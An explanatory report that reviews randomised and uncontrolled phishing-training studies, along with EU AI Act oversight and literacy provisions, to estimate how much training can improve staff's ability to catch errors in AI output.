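# What phishing training trials predict about teaching staff to catch AI errors

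## Phishing simulations, AI checking and the terms needed to compare them

Many people now work from the output of an AI system. A clerk files invoices that a model has processed, a nurse signs a discharge letter that a model has drafted, and an analyst passes on a model's summary of a contract. Few of them are AI specialists, and most of the output they see is right. Their employers still rely on them to notice when it is wrong, and often plan to train them to do so. That training needs to produce durable oversight, which means checking that still catches errors months later, in normal work, without too many false alarms. The practical question is how much durable oversight employers can expect from training.

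Phishing is fraudulent email that poses as a legitimate message to get the recipient to click a link, open a file or give up a password. Employers have taught ordinary staff to spot it for years, and researchers have measured the results on tens of thousands of workers. Spotting phishing resembles checking AI output because the bad items are rare, look plausible and arrive while the worker is busy with something else. The trial results are mixed, and email differs from AI output in several important ways, so the trials can inform an employer's expectations about teaching staff to catch AI errors but can't settle them.

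### How a phishing simulation runs

In a phishing simulation, an employer sends its own staff harmless imitation phishing emails to test or train them. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, describes a programme run in 2023 at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre whose employees include doctors, nurses, and finance, personnel and IT staff. In the study, 19,789 employees each received one simulated phishing email a month for eight months.

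Every such email carries a lure, a story meant to get the recipient to click. One of the hospital's ten emails announced a changed vacation policy, another a new dress code, another a traffic violation, and several invited the recipient to open a shared document. Employees who clicked the link failed the simulation, and only they saw a page explaining that the email was an exercise and how to recognise a real attack. Teaching material that a worker sees at the moment they fall for a simulated phishing email is called embedded training.

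According to Ho and colleagues, the method's early proponents argued that people should learn well from making a real decision and getting immediate feedback on it. But only people who click get the lesson, so someone who passes over this month's email learns nothing from the exercise, whether they recognized it as phishing or never opened it.

The teaching page can take several forms. At UC San Diego Health, some employees got a static page of tips and others got an interactive exercise with questions and answers. Each format had a generic version and a version based on the email the employee had clicked. The hospital randomly assigned people to these four groups and kept a control group whose clicks led only to a "404" error page. The control group received the same emails but no embedded teaching, so the difference between it and the four teaching groups is a fair measure of what the teaching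 added.

Researchers usually report that gap as a difference in failure rate, the share of recipients who click the link or take another unsafe action defined by the study. The rate depends on which action is counted. The UC San Diego Health study counted clicks, and a study that counted only people who then entered a password would get a lower rate from the same email. Differences between failure rates can also mislead. A drop from 10% to 8% can correctly be described as a fall of two percentage points or as a relative fall of 20%, which sounds much larger.

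Everyone takes annual awareness training on a set schedule, regardless of what they have clicked on. The hospital's personnel system assigned the course to new employees and then again 365 days after they completed it. The course's videos and quizzes covered a range of security threats, with a heavy emphasis on social engineering, meaning attacks that work by deceiving people. The hospital's compliance policy required staff to complete the course, whereas they could close the embedded training page at any time. Even so, on average only 83.7% were up to date when they received a simulated email. An employee may also take the course in January and not receive a convincing phishing email until October. An AI course given as a yearly online module would be much more like annual awareness training than like embedded training.

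### The same steps in AI checking

In this report, an AI error is an AI output that is false, unsuitable or harmful for the task, whether or not it looks wrong. Many AI errors look fine. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) cite the lawyers who filed a court brief containing six case citations that a language model had made up. A made-up citation can look normal on the page, so someone has to look for the case to catch the error.

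When an AI output arrives, the worker either accepts it as it stands or checks it against a source such as the patient's chart or the original invoice. After checking, they accept the output, correct it, or escalate it to a colleague with more knowledge or authority. Accepting a wrong output is the counterpart of clicking a phishing link, but it ordinarily doesn't bring up a training page. The wrong figure goes into the report, and the worker may hear about it weeks later or never.

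An employer can supply the missing feedback with a planted error, a known mistake that it places among AI outputs to train or test the people who check them. This is the closest equivalent in AI checking to a simulated phishing email.

Overreliance is accepting an AI output that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting or needlessly redoing one that is right. Ibrahim and colleagues define overreliance somewhat more widely, to include handing a task to an AI system when one should not have, but they agree with earlier researchers that it is a behavior, distinct from the feeling of trust. A worker who distrusts the system may still accept its output because the queue is long and checking takes time. A questionnaire showing that staff have become warier of AI after a course is therefore weak evidence that they will accept fewer wrong outputs.

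Underreliance gets less attention, probably because it rarely causes an incident. Ibrahim and colleagues trace it to users who overrate their own abilities, or who have seen a machine err and stopped trusting it. Users who underrely on a system avoid its mistakes but lose its benefit, as when a nurse rewrites every correct letter from scratch.

Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of checking for oneself, is one of several causes of overreliance. Suppose an analyst accepts an incorrect AI summary of a contract. She may have skipped the contract because the summary read well, which is automation bias, or she may have read the contract closely but lacked the legal knowledge to see the problem. A warning about automation bias could help only in the first case. A course that treats every missed error as a lapse of vigilance will therefore sometimes address the wrong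 cause, and an employer will not know how often unless it finds out why its staff miss errors.

### Why employers turn to training, and what EU law asks for

Employers turned to phishing training because their technical defences let some attacks through. Ho and colleagues cite a 2023 IBM study in which phishing was the largest single source of successful breaches, at 16%, after some twenty years of work on email filters. Regulations and insurers' guidelines also encourage training, and the US health department recommends both annual courses and monthly simulations for medium and large healthcare organisations. A multi-billion-dollar industry sells the simulations as a service. Training also appeals to employers because they can add it without redesigning anyone's job.

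Much the same is true of AI. Models still make mistakes, someone has to be responsible for catching them, and a course is the obvious first step. European Union law also pushes in this direction, though less strongly than at the start of 2026.

The EU's AI Act distinguishes the provider, which develops an AI system or has one developed and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses the system under its own authority. An employer that buys an AI tool for its staff is a deployer. Article 4, on "AI literacy", applies to both providers and deployers. It originally required them to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff, as shown in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which compares the old and new texts. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026)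 replaced this with a duty to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy". A new sentence clarifies that they need not guarantee any particular level in any individual. The legislators said they made the change because a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and weighed most on small firms.

The literacy duty has applied since 2 February 2025. According to the law firm Covington, national market surveillance authorities were to begin supervising and enforcing it on 3 August 2026.

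Neither version deals much with catching errors. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, its risks and the harm it can cause. In questions and answers that predate the amendment, the European Commission warned that asking staff to read a system's instructions might be "ineffective and insufficient" in many cases. But the Commission's guidance prescribes no curriculum, assessment or certification, as the think tank interface notes in *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace*. Article 4 calls for effort but sets no test of whether it worked, so an employer could run a course every year and record attendance without knowing whether its staff catch more wrong outputs than before.

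Article 14, on human oversight, comes closer to the checking task, but it covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, a term the article uses. For remote biometric identification, the deployer also may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Requiring two independent checks changes the work itself rather than making one checker more aware.

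The 2026 amendment changed Article 14's start dates but not its wording. The article will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that fall under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I.

A companion provision, Article 26, requires employers who deploy high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support (reproduced in SpringLex, *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*, 2024). It starts on the same dates. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, describe the division of responsibility between providers and deployers as asymmetric, because providers have to enable awareness of the bias. This division seems odd, because although the provider can put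 a warning in the manual, only the employer knows how many outputs each person has to get through in an hour.

### Why a higher catch rate does not show learning

On its own, the share of wrong outputs that staff catch is a poor measure of whether an employer's training worked, even though it is the natural one to use. An invented example shows why.

A checker reviews 1,000 AI outputs, of which 20 are wrong, so the base rate (the share of items that are bad) is 2%. She catches 10 of the 20 and mistakenly flags 49 of the 980 good outputs. After a training course, she reviews another 1,000 outputs with the same base rate and catches 12 of the 20 wrong ones. Her catch rate has risen from 50% to 60%, so the course appears to have worked.

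Judging how well someone checks AI outputs requires looking at the good outputs she flags as well as the wrong ones. Suppose each output arouses some suspicion in the checker. Wrong outputs arouse more on average, but the two groups overlap because some wrong outputs look fine and some good ones look odd. Her response threshold is the amount of suspicion she needs before flagging an output. Her sensitivity is how well she tells wrong outputs from good ones, regardless of how readily she flags them. It corresponds to how far apart the two groups are in the suspicion they arouse.

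If the course has only made her more suspicious, her threshold has dropped but her sensitivity hasn't changed. She will then catch the 12 errors and wrongly flag about 80 good outputs. If she has learned to recognise errors better, she could catch the same 12 while still wrongly flagging only 49 good outputs.

| | Wrong outputs caught (of 20) | Good outputs flagged (of 980) | Share of flags that are right |
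|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10 | 49 | 17% |
| After, more suspicious only | 12 | about 80 | 13% |
| After, better at telling them apart | 12 | 49 | 20% |

The figure of 80 comes from signal detection theory, the standard model in psychology for decisions of this kind. It measures sensitivity as

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. Before training, the catch rate is 50% and the false-alarm rate 5%, so d′ is 0 − (−1.64), or 1.64. To reach a catch rate of 60% with d′ still at 1.64, the false-alarm rate has to rise to about 8.2%, which is 80 outputs in 980. In the last row of the table d′ is 1.90. The calculation assumes that suspicion follows bell curves of equal width for good and bad outputs, and real checkers will fit that only roughly, but the direction of the trade does not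 depend on it.

A lower threshold may still be what the employer wants. In the example, it leads staff to catch two more errors and raise about 31 more false alarms. That is worthwhile if they are checking drug doses, but not if they are checking meeting notes. But the employer could perhaps have got the same shift without a course, by telling staff to flag more.

How this trade-off feels to the checker depends on the base rate. If the untrained checker reviews 1,000 outputs of which only two are wrong, she will on average catch one and wrongly flag about 50. Nearly all her flags are now false, even though her skill is the same as before.

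Phishing simulations have the same gap, because the failure rate covers only the bad items. Ho and colleagues recorded whether each person viewed the simulated email, whether they clicked, and what they did with the training page, but none of these measures shows how the person treated genuine email. An employee who stopped clicking on anything would have a perfect score. Inactive accounts pose a similar problem, since they never fail if nobody reads their email, so the researchers removed them from the data.

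Two other things can raise a catch rate without any learning, and the first is luck. A checker who catches half of all errors in the long run will catch 12 or more out of 20 about a quarter of the time, so the improvement in the example could easily be chance. Chance is harder to rule out when errors are rare, because it takes many outputs to collect enough of them.

The other is that the errors may have become easier to spot. In the hospital's simulations, the average failure rate ranged from 1.8% to 30.8%, depending on the lure. Even for two emails about staff benefits, the rates were 7.6% (open enrolment) and 30.8% (vacation policy). An employer that sent the vacation email in spring, ran a course, and sent the enrolment email in autumn would see failures fall by three quarters even if the course taught nothing. The same would happen if an employer tested staff on subtle AI errors before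 a course and obvious ones after it. Employers can avoid this problem by giving the same items to a comparison group that gets no training. They also need to count how often staff wrongly flag good outputs, to tell better judgement from greater suspicion.

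## How much phishing training reduces failures

In trials with an untrained comparison group, phishing training has mostly lowered the failure rate by one or two percentage points, or by too little to detect. Several studies without such a group report that failures halved. Much of that gap is probably due to changes that would have happened without training. In one of the more favourable studies, however, staff had to finish their training before going back to work, which may also have helped.

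### A small benefit at UC San Diego Health

The UC San Diego Health trial is the best single guide to the size of the effect because it was large, ran for eight months, and assigned training at random. Ho and colleagues had about 3,950 people in each of the five groups. The hospital also split each group into four subgroups that received the emails in different orders. Each email therefore went to both trained and untrained people in the same month, so a run of hard emails couldn't make the training look less effective than it was.

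Across the ten emails, an average of 13.8% of the control group clicked, compared with 12.0% of people in the four teaching groups. Ho and colleagues give the difference as 1.7 points. The teaching formats had similar averages, between 11.9% and 12.2%. On this evidence, if 1,000 employees each received one phishing email, training would stop about 17 of them from clicking, and about 120 would still click. The benefit varied by email without any obvious pattern. It was about three points for the building evacuation and dress code emails and close to zero for the vacation policy email, which fooled about 31% of both trained and untrained staff.

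Ho and colleagues also express the result as a 9.5% reduction, which sounds much better because it is relative. Even a noticeable relative reduction prevents few clicks when only about one person in seven clicks to begin with.

Strictly speaking, the 9.5% refers to odds. The odds of failing are the number of people who fail for each person who doesn't, so a failure rate of 13.8% means odds of 0.160. Ho and colleagues fitted a statistical model that allowed for the lure, the month, the order of the emails and each person's earlier failures. It gave an odds ratio of 0.905, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 0.863 to 0.950. Training, in other words, multiplied the odds of failing by about 0.905. For the control group's average rate, that works out as

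0.160 × 0.905 = 0.145, and 0.145 ÷ 1.145 = 12.7%

which is a fall of a little over one point. It doesn't match the 1.7 points exactly because the 1.7 comes from averaging the raw failure rates. The model leaves out the first month, when nobody had yet seen any teaching, and it adjusts for earlier failures, some of which the training may itself have prevented. The discrepancy doesn't matter much in practice. The interval excludes 1, so the training probably did something, and on either calculation the effect is between one and two points.

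The 1.7-point reduction is small partly because most people in the teaching groups had not yet been taught anything when a typical email arrived. Only those who clicked got a training page, and 9.7% of staff clicked in the first month, so about nine in ten members of the teaching groups had seen no training when the second email went out. By the end of the eighth month, 56% of staff had clicked at least once. If that share rose steadily, then on average about 30% of the teaching groups had already seen a training page when each email from the second month onwards arrived. A fall of 1.7 points across everyone would then mean a fall of nearly six points among people who had seen a page. This rough estimate assumes that the pages did nothing for people who never saw them, and it ignores that many who saw one closed it within seconds.

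For an employer that runs phishing simulations, 1.7 points is still the right number because it measures the teaching's effect across the whole workforce. It could be too low a forecast for an AI course that everybody takes, since no untrained staff would dilute the average.

The hospital's annual awareness course did reach nearly everyone, but there is no sign that it worked any better. Employees had joined at different times of year, so when a simulated email arrived, some had taken the course in the past month and others more than a year before. If the course helped and the benefit then wore off, failures should have risen with the time since the course. Instead, each additional 30 days was associated with an odds ratio for failure of 0.998 (95% confidence interval 0.996 to 1.000), if anything a very slight decrease. Because every employee had to take the course, there was no untrained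 group for comparison, and the data cannot rule out a benefit that lasted all year without fading. That seems unlikely, because earlier studies that Ho and colleagues review found that such knowledge fades within months.

The trial was also limited to one organisation and counted only clicks. The control group may have learned something too, since an employee who follows a link and lands on an error page could well become suspicious of the next link. That would make the teaching look slightly less useful than it was.

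### What happened to people who clicked and were taught

Caputo, Pfleeger and colleagues (2014), in *Going Spear Phishing*, avoided the dilution problem by comparing people who had all clicked once. They ran their trial in 2011 on 1,359 employees of a medium-sized organisation based in Washington, DC. The first email was a fake notice about changes to the recipient's timecard, and 813 employees clicked on it. Of these, 640 were in groups that saw a training page marking the email's suspicious features. The other 173 were in the control group and saw only a short notice that they had clicked on a spear-phishing email, meaning one tailored to its target.

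Three months later, Caputo and colleagues sent everyone another email. 34% of the people who had seen the training page fell for it, compared with 36% of those who had seen only the notice. The researchers had also tried four versions of the training page, which stressed either harm avoided or harm risked, and either the reader or the reader's coworkers, but they found no significant difference between the versions.

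A gap of two or three points is about what the hospital trial would predict, but the control group was too small to measure it well. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published counts, runs from a fall of about 11 points to a rise of about 6. An effect of six points among people who have seen a training page, as estimated above for the hospital, is therefore still possible. The comparison also measures only what an explanation adds to the experience of being caught, because everyone in it had been caught and knew it. If the experience itself makes people more careful, both groups would have benefited.

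The Washington trial also shows how badly a simple before-and-after comparison can mislead. Across all 1,359 employees, the click rate fell from 60% on the first email to 32% on the second. An employer with no control group would have seen clicks nearly halve after one round of training and credited the training. But people who had received no lesson did about as well as people who had. Caputo and colleagues attributed the fall to the emails themselves. The first, a timecard notice, seemed to come from inside the organisation, whereas the second offered a link to a *Washington Post* article. To prevent this problem, they had asked 50 other employees before the trial to rate how genuine various emails looked, and had picked three with the same average rating. The timecard notice was still far more convincing than they expected.

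### Training everyone in advance

An employer that wants its staff to check AI output will probably train all of them without waiting for each person to make a mistake. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, tested this approach at an American financial technology firm. The courses were mandatory and randomly assigned. Of the 12,511 people who completed the study, 6,023 watched video lectures and took a quiz, and 6,026 did the same and then practised spotting suspicious features in sample emails. The other 462 got no training until the study was over. Each person received one simulated phishing email within three months of the training period.

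Neither course made a detectable difference. Among trained staff, 10.5% clicked, compared with 9.8% of untrained staff. Rozema and Davis also measured reports to the security team, which are closer to flagging a bad AI output because the employee has to act, not just avoid clicking. Among trained staff, 9.7% reported the email, compared with 8.9% of untrained staff. Chance alone would often produce differences of this size (p = 0.450 for clicks and 0.417 for reports; values below 0.05 conventionally count as significant).

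The paper's title is somewhat stronger than its data. The control group was small because the firm needed most of its employees to complete security training for compliance reasons, and only about 45 people in the group clicked. Based on the published rates, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of training on clicks runs from a fall of about 2 percentage points to a rise of about 3.5. The hospital's 1.7-point benefit is inside that range, so the two trials don't contradict each other. A six-point effect is outside it, though only about 10% of untrained staff clicked, which also left less room for improvement. On this evidence, giving the training to everybody does not produce a large benefit.

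The comparison between the two courses is much more precise because each had about 6,000 people. After lectures alone, 10.6% of people clicked, compared with 10.4% after lectures with exercises. The exercises therefore probably reduced the click rate by at most about 1.3 percentage points, and perhaps not at all.

Rozema and Davis did find a hint that training helped more with hard emails than with easy ones. The two effects seemed to differ by 9 to 10 points. They describe the overall pattern as not significant, which is odd given that they report p = 0.014 for it. Still, the evidence is weak. The same pattern implies that training made people more likely to click on easy emails, which is hard to explain. It also depends on how a very small number of untrained people responded. If the control group received the same mix of emails as everyone else, only about 170 of them got a hard one.

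### How much depends on the lure

Rozema and Davis graded their emails with the Phish Scale, a method developed at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for rating how hard a phishing email is to detect. Raters count the email's cues, which are visible signs of a problem, such as spelling mistakes, a strange link or a sender's address that doesn't match the name. They also judge its premise alignment, meaning how well the story fits the recipient's work. The fewer the cues and the better the fit, the harder the email is to detect. In an office that no longer uses fax, a clean-looking message about a change to the staff health plan would rate as harder than a misspelled notice about a fax.

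At the financial technology firm, 7.0% of recipients clicked on easy emails, 8.7% on medium ones and 15.0% on hard ones. The gap of eight percentage points between easy and hard emails was several times as large as any average effect of training in the trials above.

Rozema and Davis take this as a large-scale validation of the Phish Scale, but their list of emails raises doubts about that. Five of the emails have identical scores, with 16 cues and high premise alignment, yet two are listed as easy, two as medium and one as hard. Another email has 18 cues, more than any other, and low premise alignment, which should make it easy, but it is listed as hard. The click rates suggest that the raters were good at judging which emails would fool people, but it is less clear that this was because of the scale.

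Click rates depend so heavily on the choice of email that rates from different organisations are almost impossible to compare. Hillman, Harel and Toch (2023), in *Evaluating Organizational Phishing Awareness Training on an Enterprise Scale*, cite earlier reviews in which the average click rate was 24% and individual results ran from 2% to 97%. Members of the UC San Diego team concluded in a 2025 Black Hat talk, *Pwning Phishing Training Through Scientific Lure Crafting*, "Whoever controls the lures, controls the failure rate!" A security department with a target of 2% can meet it by sending phishing emails that are easy to spot, as Rozema and Davis also point out.

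### The studies that report larger falls

Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025) report the most encouraging recent result in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*. Throughout 2024, they followed more than 1,300 employees of 20 European companies with the same owner. Each employee received up to ten simulated emails. Anyone who clicked a link, downloaded a file or submitted information had to complete a short corrective course before returning to normal work. The failure rate was 8.5% in January, before the training began. It fell to 2.8% in August and averaged 4.2% over the last three months of the year, about half the starting level.

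Tóth and colleagues made the training mandatory because Lain and colleagues, in *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), had found that voluntary embedded training did not help and could even make people more likely to click. This is reasonable, since many people won't read a lesson they can close. But all the employees in the European study were under the same rules, so there is no untrained group for comparison.

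Without that group, several other explanations remain open. Failure rates varied widely between emails, from zero for a fake delivery notice to 36% for a message that appeared to come from the project-tracking tool Jira. The baseline comes from January alone, so if that month's emails happened to be convincing, later months would look better whatever the staff had learned. The low point came in August, when much of the workforce was on holiday. During hiring periods, new employees made up less than 10% of the workforce but accounted for about a quarter of the failures. This could be because the training worked and they hadn't yet had much of it, or because they didn't yet know what a normal company email looks like.

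Tóth and colleagues partly address the worry about easier emails. They found that emails appealing to fear, curiosity, greed or helpfulness all lost effectiveness at a similar pace, so the fall does not come from one kind of appeal being used less. But emails can become easier in ways unrelated to the emotion they appeal to.

They put more weight on another finding, that about 70% of the people who failed once did not fail again, which they treat as evidence that the corrective course worked. (By their own counts, 35.5% of staff failed at least once and 23% failed exactly once, which gives about 65%.) Most people would avoid a second failure even without the course. On average, 5.1% of recipients failed each email in the study. At that rate, someone who fails once and then receives five more emails has a 77% chance of passing all five without having learned anything. People who click once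 are more prone to clicking than average, so the true figure without training would be lower, but nobody measured it. In the Washington trial, 64% of the people who had clicked and received no lesson avoided the next email.

Other evidence also does not suggest that training fails because it is voluntary. Rozema and Davis's courses were mandatory. The news site Cybersecurity Dive describes a 2019 study by researchers at Harvard and its affiliated health system, in which a healthcare organisation required employees who had clicked on at least five simulated emails to take a course. The course had no substantial effect on their click rates. The European programme was somewhat different from both because it stopped people immediately after a mistake and kept them from their work until they had finished the lesson. That combination could still work better than what others have tried.

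In *Measuring the Effectiveness of Embedded Phishing Exercises*, Siadati, Palka and colleagues (2017) analysed a much larger dataset of 115,080 test emails sent to 19,180 people at one organisation. According to Ho and colleagues, they concluded that training improved people's ability to identify persuasive phishing emails. Their study handles the problem of uneven emails better than most because each employee received a random selection from 26 lures. But it had no randomly chosen untrained group, so they had to use a regression model to estimate how people would have behaved without training. The accuracy of that estimate depends on how well the model accounts for differences between people who click, and so get trained, and people who don't. Anything that made the whole workforce more careful during those months, such as news of a real attack, could also be mistaken for an effect of training.

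Hillman and colleagues ran an experiment with three simulated emails at an Israeli financial institution with about 5,000 employees. Failures fell over time, but Ho and colleagues point out that this experiment also lacked a true control group, so failures may have fallen because the later emails were less convincing. The experiment was better suited to comparing versions of the programme. It showed that staff were more likely to respond to personalised emails, and that the timing of training before a simulated email made no significant difference, which agrees with the hospital's result for its annual course.

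Two sets of figures from the training industry show failures falling as staff are trained. *Spotlight on Phishing* (2021) analyses more than 420,000 emails that a consultancy sent to its clients' staff, whose click rate fell from 19% to 10% as their training went on. The most favourable figures come from KnowBe4, a security training vendor that also supplied UC San Diego Health's annual course. ITPro's *Employee phishing training is working* reports KnowBe4's finding that about a third of employees are "phish-prone" at the start, 19% after three months of training and 4.8% after a year. These are KnowBe4's before-and-after figures for its own product, with no untrained comparison group.

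The later emails are unlikely to have been easier in all of these cases, so staff behaviour probably did change as the programmes went on, though not necessarily because of the teaching. People who receive a test email every month may learn to expect the tests and recognise them. They may also warn one another, or become more careful about email because they dislike being caught. The control groups in San Diego and Washington received the simulated emails too, so any benefit from the testing itself would appear equally in trained and untrained staff and cancel out of the comparison. The small effects in those trials are therefore only what the lessons add to the testing. A full programme of tests and lessons could have a larger effect compared with no programme at all, but these trials could not measure it.

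An older experiment by Palka, which compared five treatment and control groups that had different kinds of training before an unannounced phishing test, offers some support for this reading. Sustained exercises combined with remedial training significantly improved performance, but traditional training had no positive effect. A later trial by Lain and colleagues, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), also found a small benefit, although most of it appeared to come from reminders. If that is right, employers might get more from regularly testing staff on AI errors than from explaining the errors to them.

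### Training changes knowledge more than behaviour

In *A systematic review of current cybersecurity training methods*, Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg (2023) examined 142 papers on security training, including training on phishing. Most studies reported positive effects, whatever the topic or teaching method. However, most had no experimental design. The most common approach was to test people before and after training, often in small samples, and many of the people tested were not employees.

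The same researchers, Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg, then statistically combined the results of 69 studies in a meta-analysis, *Assessing the effect of cybersecurity training on end-users* (2024). They report their results as values of d, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals' scores vary. Dividing by the standard deviation makes it possible to combine studies that used different tests. A d of zero means that training made no difference on average. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 1 means that the average trained person does better than about 84% of untrained people.

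The overall effect size (d) was 0.75, which puts the average trained person ahead of about 77% of untrained people. It was 1.02 for knowledge, attitudes and other things that are supposed to lead to better behaviour, but only 0.36 for behaviour itself, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.80. That interval includes both zero and a large effect, so the pooled studies do not establish whether training changes behaviour.

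*The way forward for cybersecurity training programs*, a Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog post by one of the researchers, reports that 48 of the 69 studies measured knowledge, intentions or attitudes and 33 measured behaviour, with some doing both. Some of the behaviour studies asked people what they did instead of observing them, which probably makes the training look more effective than it was. The figure of 0.36 comes from studies that compared separate groups of people. Games and presentations produced larger effects than discussions, but the differences between methods were not significant.

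A d of 0.36 would be a good result for phishing training. It would cut a failure rate of 13.8% to about 7.4%, assuming that people click when an email arouses too little suspicion and that suspicion follows a bell curve. The fall at UC San Diego Health, from 13.8% to 12.0%, corresponds to a d of about 0.08, which is within the Leiden interval but near the bottom. The meta-analysis also covers training on passwords and other security habits, some of which may be easier to change than how a busy person reads email.

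Security training has its largest effects on the kind of outcome a quiz measures. If an employer ended an AI course with a quiz, staff would probably do well on it, but the employer would still have to observe them at work to know whether they had become better at checking AI output.

The table sets out the main studies and the comparison that each allows.

| Study | Design | Population | Outcome | Effect |
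|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, embedded training | Randomised; control group saw an error page | 19,789 staff of a US medical centre | Clicks over eight months | 13.8% untrained, 12.0% trained; odds ratio 0.905 |
| Ho and colleagues, annual course | Comparison by time since the course; nobody untrained | Same staff | Clicks over eight months | No significant link; odds ratio 0.998 per 30 days |
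| Rozema and Davis | Randomised; only 462 untrained | 12,511 staff of a US financial technology firm | Clicks and reports on one email | Clicks 9.8% untrained, 10.5% trained; reports 8.9% and 9.7%; neither significant |
| Caputo and colleagues | Randomised; control group told they had been caught | 813 people who had clicked once, from 1,359 staff in Washington, DC | Clicks on the next email | 36% without lesson, 34% with; not significant |
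| Siadati and colleagues | Regression model; no randomised untrained group | 19,180 people at one organisation | Responses to 115,080 test emails | Better at spotting persuasive emails |
| Hillman and colleagues | Experiment on wording and timing; no untrained control group | About 5,000 staff of an Israeli financial institution | Clicks on three emails | Failures fell over time; timing of training not significant |
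| Tóth and colleagues | Before and after; no untrained group | Over 1,300 staff of 20 European companies | Unsafe actions over 12 months | 8.5% at the start, 4.2% in the last quarter |
| Prümmer and colleagues | Meta-analysis of 69 studies | Mixed, all kinds of security training | Knowledge and attitudes; behaviour | d = 1.02 for knowledge and attitudes; d = 0.36 for behaviour (−0.09 to 0.80) |

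## What workers take from training and how long it lasts

A training page can affect the person who lands on it in several ways. It may teach them something, such as how to find the real domain in a long web address. It may only remind them that phishing exists, so they check their email more carefully for a few weeks. Or it may make them worry about what will happen if they get caught again. All three lower the failure rate, so comparing only trained and untrained people doesn't show which one caused the drop.

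Training may work by giving staff knowledge, reminding them of what they already know, or making them afraid to fail. An employer needs to know which, because each calls for a different programme. People can keep knowledge for months, but only if they take it in. A reminder takes seconds to deliver and can help people who already know the rules, but its effect probably wears off. Fear works only if staff believe that failing has consequences, and it may lose the employer some goodwill. The same applies to AI errors, which staff can miss through ignorance or inattention.

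### A trial that separated the lesson from the warning

In *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, Lain and colleagues tried to separate these effects at a Swiss company with about 60,000 employees. Between August and October 2021, the company sent three simulated phishing emails to each of 4,554 randomly chosen employees, who ranged from shop and logistics staff to accountants and managers. Each email linked to a fake login page. Employees failed only if they entered a password there, which the researchers call a dangerous action. The company also recorded clicks.

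The company randomly assigned everyone to one of nine combinations of training and incentives. After a failure, employees got either an immediate training page, training the next day, or no training. They also got either warning emails, the promise of a reward for reporting phishing, or neither. The first warning email said that another failure would lead to mandatory training. If the employee failed again, a second email told them to complete that training within a week. The company sent each email the morning after the failure and copied in the employee's manager. The control group got none of these, and the company did not tell its members that they had failed.

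Lessons and warnings only reached people who had failed, so the useful comparison is among employees who failed at least once.

| What employees got after a failure | People who failed at least once | Failed exactly two emails | Failed all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (control) | 127 | 23.6% | 7.9% |
| Immediate training page only | 151 | 21.2% | 0.7% |
| Warning email only | 136 | 14.0% | 1.5% |
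| Immediate training page and warning email | 143 | 13.3% | 0.7% |
| Training the next day only | 146 | 13.7% | 0.0% |

About 31% of the control group failed again (the sum of the last two columns), compared with 22% of those who got only the training page and 15% of those who got only a warning. Both groups did significantly better than the control group. Much of the difference for the training page comes from people who failed all three emails, and there were only ten of them in the control group and one in the training group.

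The warning worked at least as well as the training page. People who got only the warning were significantly less likely to click on all three emails than people who got only the page (6.6% compared with 12.6%), though the two groups did not differ significantly in dangerous actions. The page did not significantly reduce repeat clicks compared with nothing. Adding it to the warning made little difference, since 14% of people who got both failed again.

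Lain and colleagues concluded that the benefit came from the reminder, not the content. A training page and a warning email have little in common except that both tell someone they have just fallen for a phishing test. Interviews with 25 employees, 20 of whom had failed at least two emails, supported this. Most remembered seeing the training page, but almost none had gone through it. Some had no time, and others closed it as soon as they realised the email had been a test. The few who had read the page felt they already knew the rules, even though they had failed all three emails. They blamed their workload. One said of going through email, "You just click: Next, next, next". They most valued the regular reminder to be careful.

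This is a reasonable reading, but no group in the trial got a reminder without also getting training or a threat. Every warning included a threat and was copied to the worker's manager, so fear may account for some of its effect. A neutral note saying "you entered your password on a test page yesterday" would have separated the effect of the reminder from that of fear.

The trial also can't show that the lesson was useless. Based on the published percentages, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of adding the training page to the warning runs from a fall of about 10 percentage points in repeat failures to a rise of about 7. That range includes the benefit of nearly six points estimated earlier for people at UC San Diego Health who had seen a training page. The Swiss employees had also received phishing training when they joined and a refresher every year, so they may have had little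 left to learn from a web page. Most workers have had far less training on AI errors than these employees had on phishing.

An experiment by Jensen, Dinger, Wright and Thatcher (2017) also suggests that attention matters more than rules. According to the literature review in *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), people who received mindfulness training, which teaches people to pause and pay attention to what they are doing, were less susceptible to phishing than people who received more rule-based training or none. Adding graphics to the text made no significant difference. Because mindfulness training is still a lesson, the experiment supports teaching people a different habit more than it supports reminders.

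### Delayed training, enforced training and rewards

Lain and colleagues expected delayed training to work better than a page shown immediately, because people often fall for phishing when they are busy, which is a bad time to read a lesson. Delayed training did significantly better than no training. Of the people who got it, 14% failed again, compared with 22% of those who got the immediate page, but that difference was not significant.

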